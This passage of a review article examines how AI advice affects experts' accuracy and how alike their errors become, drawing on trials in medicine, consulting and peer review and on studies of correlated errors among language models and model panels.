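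The arguments also made people more accurate in the cases where the AI was wrong. But they did not significantly improve accuracy overall. Final answers were right 73 percent of the time with the arguments and 69 percent without them, while the AI alone was right 75 percent of the time. People who had read both arguments also gave worse final probabilities, with a mean Brier score of 0.376 compared with 0.329 for the others (lower is better). The group may have moved by the right amount on average while some members moved much too far and others hardly at all.

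Some participants caught the AI's mistakes. Recchia and colleagues studied 72 conversations in which someone reached the right answer although the AI's own answer was wrong. In 20 of them, the AI happened to support the right answer during the conversation. In 40, the participant got the AI to contradict itself, pieced the answer together by asking in several different ways, or did both. Analysts can question any chatbot in the same ways.

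People can't always catch the AI's errors by checking its claims elsewhere. In a second study by the same team, people researched the AI's answers online and became more confident in them, even when the answers were wrong.

### Warnings, training and accountability

According to the Radiological Society of North America (RSNA), Dratsch suggested three remedies for automation bias in 2023: showing users the probability of each output, teaching them how the system reasons, and making them feel accountable for their own decisions. Of these, later evidence best supports showing users how far to trust each output.

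*Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* (2026) reports a trial in which 72 physicians with AI training worked through six cases with recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1. Three of the recommendations contained deliberate errors. Half the physicians also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a benchmark and, for each case, a numerical rating and a traffic light showing how far to trust the recommendation. These physicians scored 7.6 points higher than the other half (1.4 to 13.9).

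The ratings came from three other language models by different developers. Those models could easily flag errors that researchers inserted into ChatGPT's advice, but they might miss ChatGPT's own mistakes if they tend to make the same ones. The physician would then see a green light and have more reason to trust the wrong answer.

Evidence for the other remedies is weak. The physicians in Qazi and colleagues' trial had 20 hours of AI training and still did worse with faulty advice. Recchia and colleagues told half their participants about a bonus for questioning the AI well, which made no significant difference, although a bonus is different from being held accountable for a mistake.

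### The opposite mistake: ignoring good advice

All these remedies make people more cautious about advice, which is a mistake if they are already too cautious. *Third annual transplant AI symposium* summarises a talk by Pranav Rajpurkar of Harvard Medical School about an experiment with 227 radiologists who read chest X-rays. The AI alone beat 78 percent of them on one measure of accuracy and 90 percent on another, but on average the radiologists did no better with its help. His team attributed this to "automation neglect", giving the AI's output less weight than it deserves.

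Trials that also score the AI alone let us calculate how much of the possible improvement the experts achieved. This measure resembles the weight of advice, but for a whole group. *Randomized Controlled Trial of Large Language Model–Assisted Diagnostic Accuracy in Nephrology* is a recent example that used GPT-5. Clinicians included the right diagnosis among their three answers 37.2 percent of the time without AI and 57.5 percent with it, while the AI alone did so 77.1 percent of the time. The clinicians therefore achieved about half of the possible improvement.

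| Trial | Unaided | With AI | AI alone | Share of the possible gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goh and colleagues, diagnosis | 74% | 76% | 92% | 11% |
| Nephrology trial | 37.2% | 57.5% | 77.1% | 51% |
| Everett and colleagues, AI second | 75% | 82% | 87% | 58% |
| Everett and colleagues, AI first | 75% | 85% | 87% | 83% |

In the nephrology trial, clinicians rarely abandoned a correct answer after seeing the AI's advice. Their main mistake was keeping a wrong answer when the AI's was better.

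Rajpurkar proposes that the AI handle the cases in which it is confident and that clinicians handle the rest, seeing the AI's opinion only when they are unsure. In his team's data, advice helped most when the clinician was uncertain and the AI was confident, and it did harm when the AI was unsure. The scheme depends on the AI being well calibrated, because nobody would check its confident mistakes.

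Whether experts should judge before seeing advice depends on how often the advisor is wrong. Suppose judging first loses 3 points when the advice is good, roughly the difference between the two orders in Everett and colleagues' trial, and gains 13 points when the advice is misleading, as it would for the trainee teachers if they were right half the time on their own. Judging first is then worthwhile if the advisor is wrong in more than 3 / (3 + 13), or 19 percent, of cases. This threshold is only a rough illustration, because the two figures come from very different tasks and the 3-point loss may not be real. An intelligence agency often won't know its advisor's error rate on the questions it cares about, which is a reason to have analysts judge first.

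The calculation also includes only each expert's own score, which leaves out a benefit to teams. When members make their estimates before seeing the advice, those estimates can't contain the advisor's mistakes. The team can still average those initial estimates after everyone has read the advice and changed their minds.

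## Whether advised experts make the same mistakes

Advice that makes each expert more accurate can still hurt a group's judgment if it makes their mistakes more alike. To test for this, researchers need to measure how alike the experts' mistakes are.

### Measuring sameness in people

The simplest measure of uniformity is the spread of answers, such as the variance of a set of estimates. For written work, software can turn each text into a list of numbers and calculate how similar the lists are.

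The spread of experts' judgments is easy to measure because nobody has to know the right answer. It is misleading for the same reason, since it shrinks whether an advisor leads everyone to the truth or to the same mistake.

A person's common-error score is based only on the cases they got wrong. It is the average number of others in the group who also got each of those cases wrong. Someone who misread two scans, one along with five colleagues and the other along with six, has a score of 5.5.

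This score also falls when people simply make fewer mistakes. If 84 people each misread a random 32 percent of scans, about 27 of the other 83 would share any given mistake. If they each misread a random 19 percent, only about 16 would, although their errors would be just as independent. One can correct for this by converting the score into an error correlation:

r = (c − q) / (1 − q)

Here q is the average error rate and c is the share of other people who missed the same case.

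Another measure is the gap between a committee's accuracy and the accuracy it would have if its members erred independently. Three independent members who are each right 80 percent of the time produce a majority that is right 89.6 percent of the time. If the majority in real trios from the group is right only 85 percent of the time, shared errors lower their accuracy by 4.6 points. This gap matters most to a hospital board that votes on diagnoses, but it depends on the members' individual accuracy as well as their shared errors. Members who all copied the same coin toss would show no gap, because a majority of independent guessers would also be right half the time.

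### Trainees reading lung scans

He, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Tool and tutor*, used the common-error score and the committee gap in two experiments with 576 medical trainees at a large teaching hospital in China. The trainees were about 23 years old on average and were novices at reading scans. They heard an hour's lecture, watched a 25-minute workshop on ten real cases, and then judged whether the nodules in 30 lung scans were malignant or benign. Surgery had confirmed the malignant nodules, and three years without significant change had confirmed the benign ones.

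The AI advisor was a classifier trained on more than 40,000 cases. It outlined the nodule, gave a probability of cancer and listed seven features, such as volume and location. It was right on 25 of the 30 scans, and the researchers warned the trainees that it could be wrong.

In the first experiment, the researchers randomly divided 336 trainees into four groups of 84. One group never had AI, one had it only in the workshop, one only while judging the scans, and one throughout. The researchers then took every possible trio within each group and calculated its majority verdict. (The trios never actually met.)

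| AI available | Individual accuracy | Committee of three | Committee if errors were independent | Common-error score | Error correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never | 67.8% | 70.5% | 75.6% | 47.1 | 0.36 |
| In training only | 71.0% | 73.3% | 79.7% | 41.3 | 0.29 |
| During the task only | 75.5% | 82.6% | 84.9% | 25.7 | 0.09 |
| In both | 81.3% | 88.8% | 90.8% | 21.2 | 0.08 |

The last column is approximate because it comes from applying the formula above to the published averages. Voting added less than 3 points for trainees who judged the scans without AI and more than 7 points for those who had it during the task.

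#### Why an accurate advisor reduced shared errors

The trainees without AI overdiagnosed cancer. Their committees called 41.5 percent of the benign nodules malignant, so a second or third opinion often repeated the first one's mistake. Using AI during the task cut this to 13.2 percent. The experiment supports Hedden and Raghavan's objection to simple models of monoculture, that people's errors are not independent to begin with. When an advisor corrects a mistake that most of the group makes, fewer people share the errors that remain.

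Everyone saw the same AI output for a given scan, so the AI's mistakes could have become new shared errors. But trainees who had AI only during the task rejected its verdict 67 percent of the time when it was wrong and 23 percent of the time when it was right. Committees of trainees who had AI throughout were right on 88.8 percent of the scans, compared with the 83.3 percent they would have reached if everyone had copied the AI. These committees beat the AI although their average member did not, and scoring only individuals would not have shown this.

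This evidence comes from only five scans that the AI got wrong. The researchers don't report how trainees without AI did on those five, so the AI may still have misled some people who would otherwise have been right.

Giving committees AI only during the task also increased one kind of shared error, missed cancers. These committees missed 21.6 percent of the cancers, compared with 17.5 percent for committees without AI. Committees that had AI throughout missed 9.1 percent.

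#### Why AI in training left more shared errors

According to He and colleagues, trainees who saw the AI's labels in the workshop all built their idea of a malignant nodule from the same examples, so any scan that didn't fit that idea would mislead them all. AI during the task instead gave each trainee something to compare with their own reading of the scan. The researchers did not measure how trainees reasoned, and a simpler explanation is that only an advisor available during the task can correct a mistake that everyone is about to make.

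The researchers also conclude that AI in training makes errors more alike, but their evidence is mixed. The gap between real and independent committees was a little larger with AI in training than with no AI (6.4 points against 5.1), while the common-error score and the error correlation were lower. They report that the difference in gaps is statistically significant, but their test treats 5,000 random draws of committees as separate observations, even though every draw reuses the same trainees and the same 30 scans. With enough draws, almost any difference would pass such a test. AI in training probably had little effect on how similar the errors were.

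#### After the AI is gone

The second experiment tested whether the benefits last. The researchers divided 240 new trainees into three groups of 80, and all of them judged the final 15 scans without AI. One group had used the AI on the first 15 scans. Another had seen a simplified version in the workshop, with only the outline and the probability.

| Earlier help | Individual accuracy | Committee of three | Common-error score | Error correlation |
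|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 77.8% | 82.1% | 31.9 | 0.23 |
| AI on the first 15 scans | 87.7% | 93.2% | 18.4 | 0.12 |
| Simplified AI in training | 82.4% | 86.1% | 29.4 | 0.24 |

Trainees who had practised with the AI could no longer copy it, yet they were more accurate than the others and their errors overlapped less. This counts against Pfaff's fear that AI will stop junior analysts from learning, at least over a short period and for people with a prize to play for. (The top 3 percent won about 29 dollars each.)

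The result may not apply to experienced analysts who use a chatbot. A classifier gives a verdict and some measurements rather than a fluent argument, and the user can check them against the scan, which stays in view. The trainees also began with an error correlation of 0.36, above the range of 0.1 to 0.3 that Spiro gives for human forecasters. Experts with varied training share fewer mistakes that an advisor could remove, so the same advice could make their errors more alike.

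### Consultants with GPT-4

A trial with consultants had less reassuring results. In *Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier*, Dell'Acqua, McFowland and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 758 Boston Consulting Group consultants to GPT-4 as it was in April 2023, GPT-4 with a short guide to using it, or no AI.

About half the consultants developed an idea for a new shoe through 18 small tasks, from brainstorming to a press release. Graders who did not know who had used AI scored the work out of 10. Consultants without AI averaged 4.4, those with GPT-4 averaged 5.7, and those with GPT-4 and the guide averaged 5.9. In a 2023 analysis omitted from the main text of the published article, the researchers also found that the shoe ideas varied much less among consultants with GPT-4. It is unclear from that analysis whether the ideas were more alike across consultants or only within each consultant's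 list.

Quality scores varied slightly more with GPT-4 than without it, so work can become more alike in content without becoming more alike in quality. Similar shoe ideas are also not shared errors, because a shoe idea cannot be incorrect. But a company looking for one outstanding product gains little from many versions of the same proposal.

Part of the problem may be that people who consult the same model separately get similar suggestions. *AI and Its Impact on Creativity and Diversity* (2026) measured the diversity of product ideas from GPT-4o, with higher scores meaning more varied ideas. A standard prompt scored 0.679, while ideas generated in independent sessions scored 0.452. A prompt asking the model to reason step by step scored 0.698, slightly higher than the standard prompt. Consultants who each open their own chat get ideas in much the same way as in the independent sessions,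 but they can edit them.

#### When GPT-4 was wrong

The other 373 consultants had to say which of a clothing company's three brands had the most potential for growth. The researchers designed the case so that GPT-4 would probably get it wrong. The spreadsheet seemed complete, but interviews with company insiders contained details that changed the answer.

| | Chose the right brand | Random trio with at least two members right |
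|---|---|---|
| No AI | 84.5% | 94% |
| GPT-4 | 70.6% | 79% |
| GPT-4 and guide | 60% | 65% |

The last column shows calculated results for trios whose members decide alone. The consultants with GPT-4 and the guide did 24.5 points worse than the control group as individuals, and their trios would have done 29 points worse. Bad advice that reaches every member of a committee can therefore hurt the committee's performance more than the average member's.

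Other graders, who did not know the right answer, scored how coherent and persuasive the recommendations were. Consultants with GPT-4 scored higher than those without it, whether their answer was right or wrong, so a committee might also struggle to spot the mistake by discussing it.

Because the trial had only one such case, it can't show whether consultants with GPT-4 make the same mistakes across many cases. It also can't show how often GPT-4 would be wrong in ordinary consulting, since the researchers chose the case so that GPT-4 would get it wrong. The lung classifier was wrong on one scan in six, and the trainees could check its answer against the scan itself. The consultants had to find the contrary evidence in the interview notes, which is closer to what an intelligence analyst has to do.

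### Reviewers and grant screeners

Peer reviewers judge the same paper separately, so they provide a natural test of whether AI makes experts agree more. Kim, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *Use and Effects of LLMs in Peer Review*, report a randomized trial at ICML 2026, a machine-learning conference with more than 24,000 submissions. From the papers whose authors accepted either policy, the organisers randomly chose 1,686 whose reviewers could not use language models at all. For the other 15,191, they let reviewers use models to understand the paper and polish their prose, but not to judge it. (Some of those reviewers were still under the ban.)

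The policy made almost no difference to outcomes. The conference accepted 27.0 percent of papers under the ban and 26.5 percent of the others, and average scores were 3.31 and 3.32 out of 6.

Kim and colleagues did not measure agreement between reviewers, but their figures allow an indirect check. If reviewers of the same paper agreed more, high and low scores would cancel out less, and the papers' average scores would spread further apart. The standard deviation of those averages was 0.72 where the rules allowed language models and 0.74 under the ban, so there is no sign of greater agreement. This is weak evidence, because reviewers might also have bunched their scores around the middle, which would hide the effect. The trial also can't measure shared errors, because nobody knows which papers deserved acceptance.

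Many reviewers also ignored the rules. In a second comparison, the researchers randomly assigned the policies to reviewers instead of papers. Detection software classed only 48 percent of sampled reviews under the ban as human-written, compared with 35 percent where the rules allowed some AI use. The trial therefore compared heavy use of AI with somewhat lighter use.

That matters for a finding from another conference, ICLR. *When Your Reviewer is an LLM* (2025) cites an analysis in which AI-assisted reviews scored papers about 0.14 points higher than human reviews of the same papers. If AI caused that shift, it would be a shared bias, which adding reviewers doesn't reduce. But more generous reviewers may be more likely to use AI. If the two conferences' scales are comparable and the detection software is right, an effect of 0.14 would have produced a gap of only about 0.02 in the ICML trial,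 too small to detect.

*The Narrative AI Advantage* (Lane, Boussioux and colleagues, 2025) describes a randomized trial of AI advice at MIT Solve, which runs competitions for projects with a social purpose. According to a UMass seminar announcement, 72 experts and 156 community screeners judged 48 grant proposals in global health, some with recommendations and explanations from GPT-4. An earlier report on the experiment, by Ayoubi, Boussioux and colleagues (2024), found that screeners with AI shifted in one direction, toward rejecting proposals, especially on subjective criteria. The AI's written reasons influenced those subjective judgments at every level of expertise.

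*Innovating with Generative AI* (2026) also finds that the written reasons made screeners comply more with the AI, mostly when it recommended rejection, without making them better at telling its good advice from its bad. This makes it likely that screeners' errors fell on the same proposals, though the results don't show it directly. Suppose three screeners, deciding independently, would each pass an unusual but good proposal 60 percent of the time. The chance that at least one passes it is 94 percent. If the same unfavourable explanation lowers each screener's chance of passing it to 30 percent, the chance that at least one does falls to 66 percent.

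The forecasting trial by Schoenegger and colleagues, the other main test of diversity among people using a chatbot, found no consistent harm to the crowd's median forecast.

### When the whole profession uses one model

All these trials measured the AI's effect by comparing people who used it with people who used it less or not at all. If every radiologist or analyst relied on the same model, there would be no comparison group, and an error they all shared would go unnoticed until the outcome revealed it.

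Trials also use too few cases to reveal errors on rare types of case. Suppose a classifier always misreads a type of nodule that appears in 1 in 200 scans. A trial with 30 randomly chosen scans has an 86 percent chance of including none of that type. In a country with a million such scans a year, the classifier would misread about 5,000.

Participants in these trials also judged alone, whereas analysts at work read colleagues' reports. If the AI advising an analyst also shaped those reports, one mistake can seem to come from several sources. Rejecting the AI's verdict would then be harder than it was for the trainees, who had only the verdict and the scan to weigh.

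One safeguard is to keep a member of each committee away from the AI. He and colleagues did not test this, because they drew every trio from a single group, but their figures allow an estimate. Suppose a committee has two trainees who had AI throughout and a third reader who had none, and the third reader's errors are unrelated to theirs. If the third reader is as accurate as the unaided trainees, the committee would be right about 86 percent of the time, compared with 88.8 percent for three trainees with AI. The unaided reader has to be right at least 77 percent of the time to be worth including, and more often if hard scans mislead everyone. An unaided member therefore helps only if already good at the job, and a profession that relies on AI from the first day of training may have few such people.

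## Whether different AI models make the same mistakes

If a shared advisor can lead a whole committee into the same mistake, an obvious remedy is for its members to consult different advisors. Analysts could divide models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic among themselves, or each could ask all three. This remedy, which Pfaff also recommends, depends on the models making mistakes on different cases.

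### Three models on 568 questions

Spiro tested this on 568 yes-or-no questions from Metaculus that resolved between 2019 and 2025. GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro each read the question and some background, then had to reply with a single probability and no reasoning. Spiro subtracted the outcome (1 for yes, 0 for no) from each probability and correlated these errors between models.

| | GPT-4o | Claude Sonnet | Gemini 1.5 Pro | Metaculus crowd |
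|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brier score, all 568 questions | 0.183 | 0.161 | 0.182 | 0.084 |
| Brier score, 414 questions without likely leaks | 0.242 | 0.212 | 0.248 | 0.100 |

The models' errors had a correlation of 0.82 between GPT-4o and Claude and about 0.75 for the other two pairs, an average of 0.77. When their answers are averaged, N judges with error correlation r are equivalent to N / [1 + (N − 1)r] independent judges, so these three models are equivalent to about 1.2, though Spiro gives 1.3. All three also leaned toward "yes", by 7 to 14 points on average.

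The models may have learned some of the outcomes in training, so Spiro removed 154 questions on which all three gave a probability above 95 or below 5 percent and were right. The average correlation on the rest was 0.78, so learned outcomes don't explain it. But the filter is crude, because it also removes easy questions and keeps those whose outcome only one or two of the models had learned. On the remaining questions, the models' Brier scores were barely better than 0.25, the score for always answering 50 percent.

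### What the correlation measures

Each error in this calculation is the forecast minus the outcome, so when an event happens, everyone who gave it less than 100 percent was too low, and when it doesn't, everyone who gave it more than 0 was too high. Suppose two people who have never met know nothing about the questions and answer 50 percent to every one. Both have an error of −50 points whenever the event happens and +50 whenever it doesn't, so their errors correlate perfectly.

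The table gives the correlation for three pairs of forecasters who never communicate, on questions where half of the events happen.

| Both forecasters | Brier score of each | Error correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Pick a random number from 40 to 60 percent | 0.253 | 0.99 |
| Pick a random number from 0 to 100 percent | 0.333 | 0.75 |
| Are well calibrated, say 80 or 20 percent, and use separate evidence | 0.160 | 0.64 |

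The forecasters in the last pair are skilled. When an event happens, each forecasts 80 percent four times out of five and 20 percent otherwise, so the average error is 0.8 × (−0.2) + 0.2 × (−0.8) = −0.32. When it doesn't happen, the average error is +0.32. The covariance of their errors is therefore 0.32², or 0.1024, and dividing it by the variance of 0.16 gives a correlation of 0.64. For any two equally accurate, well-calibrated forecasters with separate evidence, the correlation is their Brier score divided by the questions' uncertainty, which is 0.25 here.

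Claude's Brier score was 0.161, almost the same as the skilled pair's. Much of the 0.77 correlation therefore probably arises because the models' forecasts track the same outcomes. The models were not well calibrated, so the published averages don't show how much. A better test would correlate the forecasts separately for events that happened and events that didn't. All three pairs in the table would score 0 on that test, and a positive score would mean that the models tend to make errors on the same events.

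The raw figure is still the right one to put into the averaging formula, because averaging two forecasts of 50 percent gains nothing. But Spiro's comparison of it with a range of 0.1 to 0.3 for human forecasters is misleading. That range comes from a 2014 paper by Mannes, Soll and Larrick on numerical estimates, such as temperatures and prices, and economists' forecasts of economic indicators. Estimates like these can be exactly right or err in opposite directions. A probability between 0 and 100 percent is always too low if the event happens and too high if it doesn't, so everyone's errors go in the same direction. The errors of individual people answering Spiro's 568 questions would probably also have correlated well above 0.3, so the comparison doesn't show that the models are three to five times as alike as people.

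A test on numerical estimates allows a fairer comparison between models and people. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) had 15 small models make rough estimates of quantities, some of them enormous. The average correlation between two models' errors was 0.83, but a few extreme quantities inflated it. Methods that limit their influence gave 0.64 to 0.67, still far above the human range. No people answered the same questions, but this is better evidence than Spiro's that models share more of their errors than people do.

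### Did ChatGPT change human forecasts?

Mistakes that models share do harm only if people adopt them. Spiro's second study looked for this by comparing the crowd's forecasts on 179 Metaculus questions that were open when ChatGPT came out on 30 November 2022. It used the last forecast before November 2022 and the first after 1 February 2023.

The crowd had moved slightly toward the answers that the three models later gave (r = 0.20, p = .007). But news moves people toward the truth whether or not they use AI, and the models' answers also point toward the truth. After Spiro controlled for the outcome, the crowd moved about a quarter of a point toward the models' answer for every 10 points between that answer and the crowd's old forecast (coefficient = 0.023, p = .36).

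The study had only a 23 percent chance of detecting an effect that small. Spiro suggests 500 questions would be enough, but the same method of calculation gives about 1,300. Still, the study was precise enough to rule out a large effect. The 95 percent confidence interval runs from −0.027 to 0.073, so the crowd moved at most about 7 percent of the way to the models' answers.

The result is weak evidence about later years. ChatGPT was two months old then, the models in the study came later, and the crowd forecast is a median, which hardly moves if a minority copies a chatbot. Spiro also found no change in the variance of the crowd's forecasts, but this seems to be the variance across questions, which would not measure how alike individual forecasters had become.

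A third study found that the crowd's bias across five subject areas correlated strongly with the models' before ChatGPT (r = 0.87) but not afterwards (r = −0.28). Spiro concludes that the models absorbed human biases from their training data. That is plausible, but the evidence is only five data points, and the change between the periods could easily be chance (p = .92).

The match may also arise because people and models forecast the same events. Spiro gives one bias figure per subject for the models, apparently covering both periods, and 199 of the 259 questions come from the earlier one. On technology, people and models both overestimated by 25 points before ChatGPT. If unusually few of the technology events in those questions happened, both would look biased toward "yes" even if neither had learned from the other.

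### The same wrong answers

Multiple-choice tests avoid the problem of shared outcomes, because two models that both get a question wrong can still choose different wrong answers. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025; not the Kim of the peer-review trial) measured how often two models choose the same wrong answer when both are wrong. On 14,042 questions with four options, pairs drawn from 71 models did so 60 percent of the time, compared with 33 percent by chance. On a second set of 12,032 questions, most with ten options, the rate for pairs drawn from 349 models was 42 percent, compared with 13 percent by chance.

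Models agreed more often when they came from the same company or had the same underlying design. More accurate models also agreed with each other more often, even across companies and designs. When a Google model and one from the company Writer were both wrong, they chose the same answer 99.9 percent of the time, though they have no publicly known connection.

People would probably show some of this agreement too, because some wrong options look plausible to everyone. Mistakes in the answer key would also make correct answers look like shared errors. But neither explanation easily accounts for why more accurate models agree more.

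The researchers also had 20 models rate real résumés for real jobs. In a simulation, firms hiring for the same job each used a randomly chosen model and interviewed the quarter of applicants it rated highest. Even with 20 firms, about 20 percent of applicants got no interview, compared with 0.3 percent if the firms had chosen independently. Some of the applicants without interviews were presumably unsuited to the job. When models graded other models' answers, they gave weaker models too much credit, because they marked a mistake as correct whenever they would have made it themselves. The traffic lights that rated ChatGPT's advice to physicians could be wrong in the same way.

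In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) tested a panel of nine models from seven developers, including GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-V3. In the main test, each model judged 1,000 pairs of sentences, deciding whether the second sentence followed from the first, contradicted it or did neither. A hundred people had labelled every pair, and the label most of them chose counted as correct.

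The nine models' mistakes correlated at 0.39, which makes them equivalent to 2.2 independent models. (This correlation uses only whether each answer was right or wrong, so two people guessing at random would score 0.) The panel's majority was right on 72.0 percent of the pairs, and the best single model was right on 71.8 percent. Kohli calculated that nine models with the same individual accuracy would have reached about 94 percent if their mistakes had been independent, even allowing for some pairs being harder than others.

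Choosing models from different companies reduced the correlation between their errors only slightly, from 0.44 to 0.39. The most similar pair, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, came from different companies and correlated at 0.60. Asking the models to reason step by step made their errors more alike. All nine models agreed on 319 of the pairs they judged and were wrong on 9.1 percent of those, whereas independent judges would almost never have been unanimous and wrong.

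Kohli also estimated that ten people are worth 4.0 to 5.8 independent votes on the same kinds of task, about twice as many as the nine models. This comparison favours people because their own majority answer is treated as correct, so a mistake that most of them make isn't counted.

### Crowds of models

Douven shows how known answers can distort tests of model crowds. He gave 254 questions from the prediction market Manifold to 15 models, ranging from small ones that run on a single computer to GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6. The models answered from memory.

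| Average forecast of | Brier score, first 208 questions | Brier score, 94 questions that resolved after all models' training |
|---|---|---|
| Ten cloud-based models | 0.254 | 0.312 |
| Five small local models | 0.345 | 0.340 |

The cloud-based models' lead shrank from 36 to 9 percent on newer questions, whose answers no model could have learned, and Claude Opus 4.6 fell from second place to ninth. On these questions, both groups' averages were worse than always answering 50 percent.

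Averaging all 15 models didn't help either and scored 0.313. A formula that weighted the models according to the older questions did better, scoring 0.241. It tended to give more weight to models whose errors were unlike the others' than to accurate models. Another formula, which used only the difference between Gemini Pro's and Claude Haiku's answers, scored 0.243. That formula can't produce a forecast below 27 or above 73 percent, so part of its success probably came from avoiding extreme forecasts. But the first formula had some ability to distinguish events that happened from those that didn't, ranking the event that happened higher 63 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for the plain average.

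Models that can use search results do better, but they still resemble one another. In *Diversity is the Strength of the AI Crowd*, Aitchison, Jeen and colleagues (2026) gave five models research material for 113 Metaculus questions and looked for the best combination of five forecasts. Forecasts from Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5 and Kimi K2.5 were very similar. The best combination had one forecast each from Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5 and Grok 4, and two from a model trained specifically for forecasting.

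Grok 4 was only the third most accurate model, but leaving it out of the team lowered the score most, by 1.7 points on a scale where always forecasting 50% scores 0 and perfect foresight scores 100. Leaving out GPT-5 or Gemini 3 Pro lowered it by less than 0.1, because either could replace the other. These differences are small, and the researchers picked the best of 101 possible teams using the same questions they scored it on, so another team might do best on new questions.

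Chetlapalli, Liao and colleagues (2026), in *Diverse by Reasoning*, chose a team of models without using the test questions. They grouped 25 models by how they reasoned on 350 unrelated problems, such as mathematics and planning, and took the most typical model from each of three groups. These three models predicted events better than a vote of all 25 on both benchmarks. Choosing the models that differed most didn't reliably help, perhaps because an unusual model can simply be a bad one.

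Another approach is to vary what the models read. Copies of a model that read the same documents make nearly the same errors. *Diverse Evidence, Better Forecasts* (2026) shows, in an idealized setting, that giving each copy some documents of its own always leaves some independent error for averaging to cancel. Giving the copies no documents in common doesn't work well, because they then lack the context to judge one another's arguments. An agency could therefore give each AI advisor a shared summary and a different part of the file. The benefit of letting models discuss a forecast seems to depend on which models take part. Xu and colleagues cite a study in which discussion improved the accuracy of groups of different models but not of groups made up of one model.

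Spiro tested GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro, which date from 2024, and developers have since replaced even GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6. The best AI systems now forecast about as well as superforecasters on ForecastBench. Better accuracy should lower a correlation like Spiro's even if the models are no more independent than before. The errors of two well-calibrated forecasters with separate evidence correlate at 0.64 if their Brier scores are 0.16, but at only 0.34 if their scores are 0.084. A lower figure for newer models would therefore not prove that they had become more independent. Kim and colleagues found that more accurate models err more alike, which suggests that newer models have become less independent.

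### Advice from several AIs at once

An expert who asks several models also has to combine their answers. *More Isn't Always Better* (Tsuchiya and Baba, 2026) tested how well people do this in an online experiment with 348 participants in Japan. Each made 50 predictions of one kind: whether someone earned more than $50,000 a year, whether a defendant would reoffend, or whether someone on a speed date would want to meet their partner again. Participants answered first, then saw advice from one, three or five AIs and could change their answer. The AIs were simple statistical models, each right 70 percent of the time, and GPT-4o wrote their explanations.

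People were right 64 percent of the time before seeing any advice. On the income task, they reached 73.7 percent with three AIs and 70.6 percent with one. On the dating task, three AIs also beat one by about 4 points, but they made no significant difference on the reoffending task. Five AIs were not significantly better than one on any task.

Unanimity had a strong effect. The table covers people whose first answer differed from the majority of a three-AI panel.

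| Task | Adopted a correct majority's answer: unanimous panel | Same, with one dissenter | Kept their own correct answer against a wrong majority: unanimous panel | Same, with one dissenter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income | 90% | 46% | 21% | 60% |
| Reoffending | 54% | 31% | 42% | 75% |
| Dating | 59% | 37% | 32% | 65% |

A single dissenting AI made people much better at resisting bad advice and much worse at accepting good advice. People became more confident after unanimous advice and less confident after a split. When five AIs split three to two, accuracy didn't improve, and some participants said that disagreement confused them. Giving the AIs faces, names and a conversational tone made no difference to accuracy.

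Following a unanimous panel was often sensible here, because unanimous panels were usually right. But people also follow agreement that carries no information. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), an AI combined several kinds of data and showed participants what each kind suggested. By design, its advice was right 75 percent of the time whether or not the different kinds of data agreed, but participants still followed it more when they agreed. An analyst who gets the same answer from three similar chatbots could easily put too much weight on their agreement, much like the ACH users who counted correlated evidence twice.

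### How often a panel should disagree

Advisors who never disagree are suspicious, because independent ones would sometimes split. Sasahara, Naito and Fujie (2026), in *A latent dimension of Condorcet's jury theorem for multiple AI advisers*, calculated how often. They count a panel as split if at least two advisors are on each side. With K independent advisors, each right with probability p and wrong with probability q = 1 − p, the chance of a split is

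1 − q^(K−1) (Kp + q) − p^(K−1) (Kq + p)

The two subtracted terms are the probability that at most one advisor is right and the probability that at most one is wrong. With 20 advisors who are each right 90 percent of the time, the majority is almost certain to be right, but the panel still splits on 61 percent of questions. A user who took every split as a sign of failure would lose confidence in a panel whose majority is almost always right.

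Sasahara and colleagues emphasise a boundary at 80 percent accuracy. If advisors are less accurate than that, a large enough panel splits at least as often as its majority is right. The panel needs 6 advisors at 60 percent accuracy, 14 at 70 percent and 32 at 75 percent. At 80 percent or above, no panel is large enough. The boundary has little practical importance, because the majority can be right even when the panel is split.

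The size of the majority matters more. With 14 independent advisors who are each right 70 percent of the time, the majority is right 94 percent of the time overall but only 84.5 percent of the time when the vote is 8 to 6. The six dissenters cancel six of the majority's votes, so an 8–6 vote is no stronger evidence than two advisors who agree.

An agency can use the same reasoning to check its AI advisors before the true answers are known. Five independent advisors who are each right 80 percent of the time should all agree on about 33 percent of yes-or-no questions. If they agree on 70 percent, they may be sharing errors, or many of the questions may be easy. For example, if all five are always right on half of the questions and right 60 percent of the time on the rest, they still average 80 percent accuracy but agree on 54 percent of questions, even though their errors are independent. Sasahara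 and colleagues therefore advise adjusting for difficulty before treating a lack of dissent as evidence.

The nine models in Kohli's panel all agreed on 32 percent of the sentence pairs. If every pair were equally hard, nine independent models with the same average accuracy would all agree on about 3 percent, so the panel's models may not be independent.

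## Financial analysts before and after AI tools

Most of the evidence on experts with AI comes from experiments that last an hour or two. Researchers can study AI's effects over years of real work by looking at stock analysts. These analysts work for banks and brokerages, follow particular companies and publish reports that forecast each company's earnings per share. Every forecast has a date, and the company later announces the true figure. Several analysts usually cover the same company, so researchers can compare their forecasts of the same number.

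Stock analysts also tend to stay close to the consensus, the average of other analysts' forecasts. Finance researchers call this herding and studied it long before chatbots. Clement and Tse examined in 2005 what kinds of analysts do it. Herding can make sense for analysts because being wrong alone is more embarrassing than being wrong with everyone else, but it wastes information. Suppose the consensus is $2.00 a share and an analyst's own research points to $2.40. If the analyst publishes $2.10, investors see only a quarter of the difference.

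In this literature, a bold forecast is one that moves away from both the consensus and the analyst's own previous forecast. AI tools could make bold forecasts rarer by giving every analyst the same starting point, or more common by giving analysts time to do their own research.

### FactSet's Mercury

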